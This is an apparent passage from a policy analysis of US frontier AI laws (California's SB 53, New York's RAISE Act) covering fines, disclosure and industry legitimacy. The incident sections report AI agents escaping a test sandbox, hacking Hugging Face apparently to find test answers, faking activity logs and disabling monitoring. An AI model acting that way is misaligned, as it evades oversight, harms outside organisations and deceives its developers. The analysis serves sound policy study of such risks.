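The vetoed and discarded American bills tied fines to the cost of computing, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains for SB 1047, so their penalties would have grown with the models. The current laws set fixed sums, which will shrink relative to revenue each year the industry grows. A court could find many violations at once, but even a hundred fines of $1 million would equal about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue. In New York, a company that refused to file its disclosure statement for a year would owe $365,000, plus its unpaid fees.

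Those fees are new under the final RAISE Act, which makes large developers share the cost of the office that oversees them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office only made its first full-time hire in September 2026, so the bill should be small at first. For a larger regulator, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that the commission for frontier companies in a proposed ballot measure would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. If it cost $50 million and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $10 million, which is a little over an hour of Anthropic's revenue.

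Delay costs far more than any of these sums. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent between the second and third quarters, or about 3 percent a week. If holding back a new model for one week set that growth back by a week, the company would lose nearly half a billion dollars over the following quarter. This is an upper estimate, because not all growth comes from new models. Still, Anthropic has a strong reason to avoid delay, because many of its computing costs are fixed while its revenue depends on use, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes. The American fines are too small to offset that pressure, and the direct costs of compliance are smaller still, but the European fine is large enough to matter.

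### Indirect costs

Defenders of modest rules can point to five less direct effects. There is no publicly documented case of any of them delaying a frontier release, so their size has to be estimated from what the laws require.

A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases the model and can be fined for misleading statements, so its lawyers have to check the report's claims before release. That might take days, and they can do most of it while testing continues.

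Older laws already punished deception more severely. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the company's safety promises deceptive and its conduct a public nuisance, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the claims rest on public nuisance and on the state's ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, neither of which depends on SB 53. If Bonta wins, the order could slow OpenAI more than any SB 53 fine and would show that a state can act without a frontier AI law. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that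 every major laboratory has identified.

Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's own publications. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. SB 53 does not require public reports of this kind, so companies that see them quoted in lawsuits may publish fewer. Companies would find it harder to withhold a required report, although they would still choose much of its wording.

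New York's RAISE Act will add to the records developers keep. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to keep evaluations, approvals and support for their public statements, and notes that they must keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years. Private citizens can't sue under the act, but they can use such records in an ordinary negligence case. If a release report describes a weakness that the developer has not repaired, its lawyers might worry that a jury will one day read the report and insist on a repair, which could take weeks, or they might soften the description, which takes an afternoon.

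**Protected staff.** Employees can sue a company that breaks SB 53's ban on retaliation. The California Legislature's analysts took these protections seriously, expecting potentially significant state costs from enforcing them when they reviewed an earlier draft. A manager who wants to skip a promised test has to consider that a tester may tell the attorney general. Running the test would delay the release for as long as the test takes, perhaps weeks or months. Of the five, this is the most likely to delay a release, but only if the company's framework promised the test. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

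No model has to wait for the yearly outside audit in Illinois. Audits would delay releases only if a law required an auditor's review before each one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes extra reviews after important changes, such as new releases and serious incidents, but the two most demanding levels of audit it describes are not yet feasible, according to the paper. At present, developers usually give outside assessors access through private contracts and can influence when the work happens. New York's new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems and help the state review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, but a poor review would not stop a release.

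Audits would cause even less delay if auditors competed to be lenient, as Charlie Bullock predicted they would under Anthropic's draft bill. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and a public body that can strike off bad auditors. A California bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and meet minimum standards. Without safeguards like these, the Illinois audit could become quicker and cheaper each year as developers learn which auditors are lenient.

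### How a cheap rule could still ease the race

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, argues that a legal minimum would stop AI companies from shortening their tests to keep up with rivals. His argument does not depend on the rules being costly. His article *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* describes how the pressure to release early grows with each new model. A careful company that loses customers to a rival testing for half as long cuts its own tests from six months to three, then two, then one. Senator Scott Wiener's office similarly said SB 53 would "establish a level playing field".

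Whether a small fine is enough depends on what the companies want. If a developer would gain $400 million by dropping a test, whatever its rivals did, it would drop the test and pay a $1 million fine. But a developer might prefer to keep the test, because a public failure is expensive too, and drop it only for fear that a rival was about to. That developer needs only a good reason to expect its rivals to keep testing. A statute can provide one even if the fine is small, since large companies usually obey clear legal duties and a rival's breach may become public.

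Anthropic describes itself as a company of the second sort. Its policy since February makes its strictest safeguards conditional on competitors adopting them too, and Mowshowitz reads its stock market filing to mean that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company has an obvious interest in describing itself this way, but if several developers think the way Anthropic says it does, a cheap rule that applied to all of them could preserve a great deal of testing.

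Preserving it would count against P1 only in a limited sense. Development would be no slower than it is today, but it might be slower than it would have been without the rule. That difference is hard to observe because the evidence would be test periods that did not shrink.

### When the common minimum fails

The law New York adopted is weaker than the one Bores was defending. His article listed a duty not to release a model if the company's own tests found it would unreasonably risk catastrophic harm. The final act leaves that decision to the company and sets no minimum testing period. The rival in his example could publish a framework that promises three months of tests, carry them out and comply fully, and the careful company would still lose customers. Bores compares the act with New York's data security law, but that law requires "reasonable" protection, so the attorney general can sue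 a company whose precautions were too weak, while the RAISE Act doesn't let her sue over a weak framework.

A common minimum also changes nothing when every company already meets it. Bores himself wrote, in a passage Rinehart quotes, that the RAISE Act would not require many changes from what the vast majority of AI companies were doing. For those companies, the rule guards against backsliding. It requires a real change only from a company that had published little, and then mostly in what it publishes. New York's regulators may later require more reporting and publication without a new statute, but they have no comparable power to require longer tests.

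The EU's code of practice goes further. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged its safety chapter to be "far beyond current industry practices". Before releasing a new model, a developer that follows the code has to identify the model's risks, decide whether they are acceptable and reduce them if they are not. Reducing them could delay the release, though the developer has a large say in what counts as acceptable. CSET added that the code's benefit depends on wide adoption, and the code is voluntary. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of models still in training, which would also go beyond what current American laws require.

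Competitors that a rule doesn't cover can undo its effect. The RAISE Act covers any large developer whose frontier model operates in New York, wherever the company is based, so a Chinese company that sold such a model there would have to comply. A company that stayed out of the state, trained below the computing threshold or earned less than $500 million a year would escape most of the duties. If that company were a serious competitor, the others would still have a reason to shorten their tests, for fear of losing customers to it.

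The danger grows with the burden a rule imposes. A developer can publish a framework without losing ground to a competitor abroad, because publishing takes its staff only a few weeks. If a law required three more months of testing, the same developer could lose a generation of customers to that competitor and would have a strong argument for repeal. American legislators have so far avoided this problem by choosing requirements too light to slow the companies they cover.

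## What do disclosure and incident reports reveal that was not already known?

A requirement too light to slow a company may still give the government information the company would have kept private. Defenders of modest rules often give this as their main reason for starting with disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare for governments, uses the same term.

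Singer and his colleagues think SB 53 can ease the dilemma because it makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. They have some stake in that view, since Singer helped write the expert report behind the law and one of his colleagues has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the companies' reports.

Their argument needs two things to be true. The reports must tell lawmakers something new, and lawmakers must act on it.

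### The first year of California's reports

The frameworks and transparency reports that SB 53 requires added little, since most large developers were already publishing them. Cal OES acknowledges on its reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, that this was already industry practice among the major companies, though it says some reported too little or too inconsistently.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company had rated a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on such models, in case they deceived their overseers or sabotaged safety research, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework and that the rating alone did not trigger the safeguards. But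 it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report it released with the model (Fortune, 2026).

The Midas Project needed only documents that OpenAI had published, and OpenAI was publishing documents of that kind before any law required it to. SB 53 made a mismatch between those documents a possible offence, which gave OpenAI a stronger reason to explain itself. Outsiders learned that OpenAI disagreed with their reading of a sentence they had taken as a promise, but they learned nothing new about what the model could do.

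Incident reports and summaries of internal risks go to the state in confidence, and the first public digest of incidents is not due until 2027. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that had analysed the bill, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. She also said that none of the companies had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. Seven months after the law took effect, neither the public nor Bauer-Kahan could tell whether a company had nothing to report or was hiding an incident.

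### The incidents of 2026

The hearing took place because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models worked in a "sandbox", an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. Then they attacked Hugging Face, apparently because it might hold the answers to the test.

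Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had carried it out. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says the attack lasted about two and a half days and that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing earlier signs that its agents had escaped.

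Other incidents became public over the following weeks. None of them reached the public through SB 53.

| Incident | Who made it public | Did SB 53 require a report to the state? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website, May | Reuters, in September | No, according to Mission Local |
| An unreleased OpenAI model leaves its sandbox and posts to GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI, 20 July | Unlikely, since it injured nobody |
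| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | No, according to a Cal OES official |
| Anthropic and Meta models enter other organizations' systems | The companies, after OpenAI's announcement | No, according to Mission Local |
| OpenAI agents interact in unexpected ways with US government websites | OpenAI, in late September | Unlikely, since it injured nobody |

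At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that the legislature had not intended SB 53 to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law arguably did not apply. The attack caused no injuries and limited damage, so it could count only as a model deceiving its own developer, and it had to meet every part of that narrow definition.

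OpenAI's models had evaded its restrictions, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide this. Investigators reported in August that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case. The exclusion for tests that provoke deception probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether its models would attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought it would be hardest to show that the attack had materially increased the risk of catastrophe, because it fell far short of the mass deaths or damage the law is meant to prevent.

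They also point out that the reporting conditions are circular. Officials often need the details a report is supposed to supply to judge whether an incident involved deception or revealed a greater risk. Under SB 53, the company has to settle these questions before it knows whether it must report.

Even if the law had applied, the public would not have learned of the incident sooner. OpenAI would have had 15 days to send a confidential report, and it made its public announcement within five days of Hugging Face's. Arnold and Llerena say the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary, so OpenAI's brief announcement probably told the public more than the report would have contained.

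KQED contrasts this with an older California law that requires a hacked company to disclose that it lost people's data. No similar law requires a company to tell the public when its model did the hacking.

### What lawmakers did with the news

Officials responded quickly. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter about the attack on behalf of several states. In September a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI developers, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation. Governor Newsom ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents and signed two bills to strengthen safeguards (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Two days later California published recommendations for safety standards, continuing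 oversight of developers and emergency powers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

Congress moved more slowly. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to investigate AI failures and advise Congress on them, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats have signalled that they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The Democratic rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would widen incident reporting and require disclosure when AI systems help build their successors.

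This supports half of the defenders' argument. Lawmakers who learned of a concrete failure asked for stronger rules within weeks, though Congress has yet to pass any. But they learned of it from a victim, a news agency and the companies themselves. SB 53 helped in a smaller way, because legislators could summon an official to explain why it had not applied, and they had a text to amend. An attack on this scale would probably have prompted a hearing even without the law.

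Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it would have required audits and measures to prevent such escapes. Both men campaigned for the bill. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have tested its models differently under it, but the audits would at least have given an outsider a reason to look before July.

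OpenAI invited the testing organizations METR and Redwood Research to investigate afterwards. It let them examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Calvin praised their report but said that it contained little about the company's organizational failures.

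Arnold and Llerena warn that voluntary disclosure also penalizes developers, since those that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that stay silent. In late July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed such escapes, and that others might have had them without saying so. Meta announced its own soon afterwards.

### When does silence mislead?

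An invented example shows how useful a reporting rule is when it misses some dangers. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that continued frontier development is dangerous in a way nobody outside the companies can see. If it is, unlimited development will do society 100 units of harm. A legal limit would prevent all of that harm, but would do 20 units of harm itself by delaying useful products.

Without any reports, the expected loss from having no limit is 25 (a quarter of 100). Lawmakers who want to minimize expected loss therefore impose the limit, which brings a loss of 20.

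Now suppose that companies must report, and that their reports catch 60 percent of the dangers with no false alarms. In 15 cases out of 100, a report arrives and lawmakers impose the limit, which adds 3 to the average cost. In 10 cases, the danger exists but no report arrives, so lawmakers impose no limit, which adds 10. In the other 75, there is no danger and no cost. The average cost falls to 13.

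If the reports catch only 20 percent of the dangers, lawmakers learn very little from the absence of a report. Of every 100 cases, 95 bring no report, and the danger is real in 20 of those, or 21 percent. The expected loss without a limit is therefore still slightly higher than the loss from imposing one. Careful lawmakers keep the limit and lose 20, as they would have without the reports. Lawmakers who take the absence of a report as a sign of safety drop the limit and have an expected loss of 21, with 1 from the few cases that bring a report and 20 from the dangers that the reports missed.

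| Share of dangers that reports catch | Average cost if lawmakers always impose the limit | Average cost if they impose it only after a report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 25 |
| 20% | 20 | 21 |
| 25% | 20 | 20 |
| 60% | 20 | 13 |

In this example, a lack of reported dangers justifies dropping the limit only if the reports catch more than a quarter of the dangers. Below that, the reports can harm only lawmakers who mistake weak evidence of safety for strong evidence. That mistake is a precise version of what critics fear from modest rules.

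A second lesson from the example favours the defenders. The example assumes that lawmakers would have imposed a limit if they had heard nothing, but American lawmakers have not limited frontier development. A more realistic starting point is therefore the loss of 25 that society bears when there is neither a limit nor a report. Even reports that catch only a fifth of the dangers reduce that loss to 21, including when lawmakers misread every silence. In the example, a weak reporting rule does harm only where it displaces a limit that lawmakers would otherwise have adopted.

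That gain disappears if nobody acts on a report that reveals a problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it found in a model already on the market. Lawmakers would have to respond themselves after receiving the report through a confidential system.

The share of real dangers that California's system catches is hard to estimate, but it seems close to zero for the kind of failure that occurred in 2026, in which a model escapes during testing and injures no one. In early July, someone relying only on the industry's incident reports could have concluded that its models were under control. Few lawmakers believed this after the attack, because they had heard about the attack from other sources.

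When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He then signed the weaker SB 53, though he later said that it did "a little, not enough". So he does not seem to have mistaken it for a solution. Voters, who hear less about its gaps, could be easier to reassure.

### What older disclosure laws revealed

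In 1986, two years after the Bhopal disaster, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, the public register of factories' emissions that King and Lenox later used to study Responsible Care. Companies had to report how much of each listed chemical every plant released. The EPA published the first figures in June 1989.

James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that the more a company polluted, the more likely journalists were to write about its emissions. It also found that 436 listed companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures came out. Investors who already knew the figures would have had no reason to sell, so the register gave them new information. The loss was small for a large manufacturer, but it came from a law that required only publication.

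The figures also reached Congress, where supporters of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments used them to argue for strict controls. They showed that factories were releasing more than two billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year. The bill was already under discussion, so the register did not create the demand for it, but it gave legislators a number that companies could not call alarmist, because they had supplied it themselves. Singer and his colleagues hope for something similar from SB 53.

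Later research weakened the claim that publicity made factories cleaner. Companies reported large reductions through the 1990s, but they usually estimated their emissions instead of measuring them. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors, which did not always show drops as large as the companies claimed. Lori Bennear's *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) examined the rule that a plant must report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount. A plant that falls just below the threshold disappears from the register even though it still pollutes. She estimated that this could explain as much as 40 percent of the decline that Massachusetts plants reported. Other environmental laws also became stricter in those years, and every plant above the thresholds had to report, so researchers had no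 obvious comparison group.

Drinking water provides a cleaner test. In 1996 Congress required water suppliers to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of health standards. Only the larger suppliers had to mail it to every household. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Bennear and Sheila Olmstead used records of 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 to compare larger and smaller suppliers before and after the change. Among those that had to mail the reports, total violations fell by 30 to 44 percent, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

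Households can't easily change their water supplier, so the utilities had little reason to fear losing customers. They may have feared complaints to local politicians, or the embarrassment of telling every customer in writing about a violation. Either way, requiring them to inform the public improved their product without any new limit on it. Frontier developers also care about embarrassment, and some of their customers could leave.

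SB 53 lacks several features that made these laws effective. The emissions register and the water reports named each company or supplier, used common units and were given directly to the public. California's digest will leave out names, and developers don't have to run the same tests, so readers can't rank the companies. The older laws also had an easier task, because chemists knew how to measure lead in water long before Congress told suppliers to report it.

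### What a safety report cannot show

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks, the kind of document that frontier laws require, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so a much better framework is possible without any new science.

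Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not already listed. Many used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps, including pausing development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that an outsider often can't predict what a company will do or determine afterwards whether it kept its word. They also noted that it was legally unclear what would count under SB 53 as a company violating its own framework. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI a few months later centered on that kind of uncertainty.

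The scores have limits. Siméon Campos, who called scaling policies "risk management done wrong", is one of the researchers, and he helped develop the method behind the criteria. The scores also measure only what a company has committed to in writing, which may differ from what it does. But SB 53 can enforce only what is in the documents, so vague wording limits the law, and the unannounced revisions that Zhu counted make it even harder to hold a company to an earlier promise.

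The tests behind the documents observe what a model does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such observation can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks a hidden aim, because a model that conceals an aim during testing leaves the same record as one that has none. Of the seven laws and guidelines they compared most closely, they rated SB 53 the hardest to verify, because its claims about catastrophic risk presume access to a model's inner workings that independent evaluators do not have. The rating depends on their own reading of each text. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

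Better methods of detecting deception exist. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which a technique that reads a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 percent of its deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. Outside evaluators would need the developer's permission to examine a model this way.

Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict officials from sharing the summaries developers give them about models used internally, even though the federal government would often be the one to act on a threat to national security. An alarming finding could therefore stay in a state office with little authority to respond.

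## Would the race continue without regulators' approval?

A state office that cannot act on an alarming report does nothing to stop the developer that sent it. Critics think the office may even help the developer, because filing reports makes a company look supervised. They believe the race depends on people accepting it as responsible, which is the fourth premise of the charge (P4).

Frontier developers need other people's support. Investors pay for the computers, researchers build the models, customers buy them, governments permit the work, and towns make room for data centres. Any of these groups could slow the race by withdrawing its support. But P4 helps the charge only if a law that requires safety reports would keep them from withdrawing it.

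### Investors

Investors paid for the race before any American law covered frontier models. *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs figures showing that the largest data-centre operators spent $477 billion on capital projects from 2022 to 2024. In mid-2025, before California passed SB 53, the bank expected them to spend $1.15 trillion from 2025 to 2027, more than twice as much. About a year later, it thought they might spend $1.1 trillion in 2027 alone. California and New York had enacted their laws by then, so the laws may have encouraged some of the increase, but the bank had expected a very large increase before either law was enacted.

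Share prices offer a quicker test, because investors who think a law matters can trade on it within hours. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stronger Californian bill, on Sunday 29 September 2024. The veto should have been good news for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train frontier models, but its shares fell before the market opened on Monday, after China had asked its companies to promote domestic chips, according to Schwab Network's *China Pushes Against Nvidia (NVDA) & A.I. Safety Bill Vetoed* (2024). Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The next day Nvidia's market value passed $4.5 trillion for the first time, amid news of large data-centre contracts. These two days are weak evidence, since investors may have expected both decisions, but they don't suggest that investors cared much about either bill.

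Two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the US elections of November 2026, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell more than 5 percent and share prices lost over $2 trillion in value, according to KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). Investors feared that Congress and the states would restrict AI and the building of data centres. CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans* reports that three data-centre operators fell more than 15 percent, while Amazon fell 3.3 percent and Alphabet, Google's parent company, 1.5 percent. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 percent of the capacity due to open in the United States in 2028. Doubts about whether AI spending would pay off were already pushing shares down, so the elections explain only part of the fall.

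The day before, shares of the largest technology companies had held up better because some investors bet that slower construction would restrain the companies' spending. Those investors apparently thought the companies could benefit from a limit that applied to all of them. That fits the usual account of the race, in which each developer spends more than it would like because its rivals do.

Investors believe that governments can slow the race, which supports part of P4. But they sold because they feared limits, and a safety report would not have removed that fear. A disclosure law would reassure them only if they expected Congress to pass it instead of something stricter. In that case, it could reassure them even if no voter thought better of AI companies.

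### Staff and customers

Employees have forced a frontier developer to change course at least once. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days. The employees had used their leverage to bring back the man who had led OpenAI's expansion.

When staff object to their employer's work, the work often continues elsewhere. Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, and Palantir and others took over the work. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month he joined Anthropic, which also builds frontier models.

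A safety law might persuade some worried employees to stay. SB 53 protects certain staff who report dangers, so a tester with doubts has an alternative to resigning. But a developer that wants to cut corners may not want to keep an employee who could report it.

Customers have been less of an obstacle to developers. Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the third quarter of 2026, even as the public learned that its models, like OpenAI's, had entered other organizations' systems without permission. A hospital's lawyers may more readily approve a contract with a developer covered by a safety statute. But sales were growing quickly before any such statute existed, and a customer who loses faith in one developer can buy from another, which still funds the race.

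### Governments that already approve

The federal government has encouraged AI companies to move fast and has tried to stop states from regulating them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Executive Order 14365).

Two months later the White House opposed a Utah bill, HB 286, that closely resembled SB 53. It used the same computing and revenue thresholds and would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its author, Doug Fiefia, still won a Republican primary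 that June, beating a sitting senator by more than two to one.

If modest rules helped legitimize the race, an administration that wanted AI companies to move faster should have welcomed Utah's bill. The White House may have opposed it because it misjudged its own interests or because it cared more about having a single national rule. Either way, the companies increased their spending in a year when the federal government was fighting the laws that are supposed to legitimize them.

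Officials also justify the race by pointing to competition with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead. Abiri cites Vice President Vance, who warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and OpenAI, which warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

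Abiri thinks the sacrifice produces no lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. That is a good objection to the policy, but it does not support P4. An official who believes the country must win will back the race whether or not developers publish safety reports, even if the official is wrong about what winning requires.

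The US government has not always put its AI lead over China first. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. Members of both parties now want to tighten the rules. Some officials may therefore be using the rivalry to defend a policy they favour for commercial reasons, and angry voters can more easily get officials to give up commercial goals than national survival.

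Washington can also stop a developer when it wants to, even though Congress has passed no frontier AI law. In June 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic suspend its best models. The company had endorsed SB 53 and was already publishing its frameworks, but it still needed the president's approval.

### Communities that can refuse a data centre

The towns and states that host data centres have gone furthest in withholding approval. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York paused state environmental permits for the largest new data centres for up to a year instead of signing a broader bill that the legislature had passed in June, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026).

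New York was the first state to impose such a pause, seven months after Hochul signed the RAISE Act. If frontier safety laws won acceptance for the industry, New York should have been among the last states to impose one. But the act does not apply until 2027, and probably few New Yorkers have heard of it.

A safety law about catastrophic risk also fails to address most objections to data centres, such as worries about water supply. In August 2026 researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centres, and 65 percent opposed having one built in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent the quality of local life and 10 percent the cost of utilities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

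Attitudes to AI may matter more than that last figure suggests. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in exit polls that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. A law that made people feel safer about AI might therefore reduce some of the opposition. However, exit polls cannot show which opinion came first, and someone who dislikes the noise of a nearby data centre may come to dislike AI because of it.

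Voters approved 40 of the 41 local measures against data centres on the November ballot. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for the House, but the subject came last of the poll's five issues, well behind government corruption and the cost of living, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). Democrats who had promised to pause data centre construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia.

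This opposition has so far delayed little construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports the results of a check by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which compared more than 300 local bans and pauses with the records of individual projects. Together with New York's order, the bans would probably delay about 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, or about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts that developers expect to open in 2027. Most of the bans freeze new applications but leave existing approvals in place. Others expire before a project needs its permit, or cover land that nobody planned to use.

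Data Center Watch, a tracker, found far more disruption, with 75 projects blocked or delayed by opponents in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation* (2026). It counts projects that met any successful opposition, while SemiAnalysis assesses whether a legal pause will change a data centre's opening date. P4 is about the speed of the race, so SemiAnalysis's count is the better guide, but a blocked proposal could still reduce capacity after 2027.

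Developers can also overcome or avoid local opposition. Some have sued, and Mondaq notes that several jurisdictions have withdrawn or replaced their bans in response. Others can build elsewhere. New York had only nine large data centres when Hochul issued her order, Getlen reports, while Texas had 129 and developers planned 241 more there. Analysts in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* expected tighter oversight rather than broad bans, with some projects moving to other states. A community can block a particular data centre, but it would have difficulty slowing the race unless many of the states where developers want to build refuse at the same time.

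### The Texas questionnaire

Texas therefore matters more than New York. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT, which runs the state's main electricity grid, to stop connecting new data centres until it had audited them. Businesses had asked for 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times the state's record demand, and data centres made up about 90 percent of the requests, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Most of these projects could not have connected soon even without the pause.

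The order also had large gaps. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reports that the order did not cover sites that already had approval, sites with their own power plants, or the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. Abbott closed some of these gaps on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres until ERCOT finished its review. The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) says that he set no end date.

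Meanwhile, the industry tried to win back Governor Abbott's approval. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) describes a growing group of operators that had signed up to his standards within a week of the first order.

For the audit, itself a disclosure exercise, ERCOT sent 461 projects about 130 questions on matters such as water use, finances and ownership. It planned to publish its overall findings but keep each company's answers confidential, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). California treats the incident reports it receives under SB 53 similarly.

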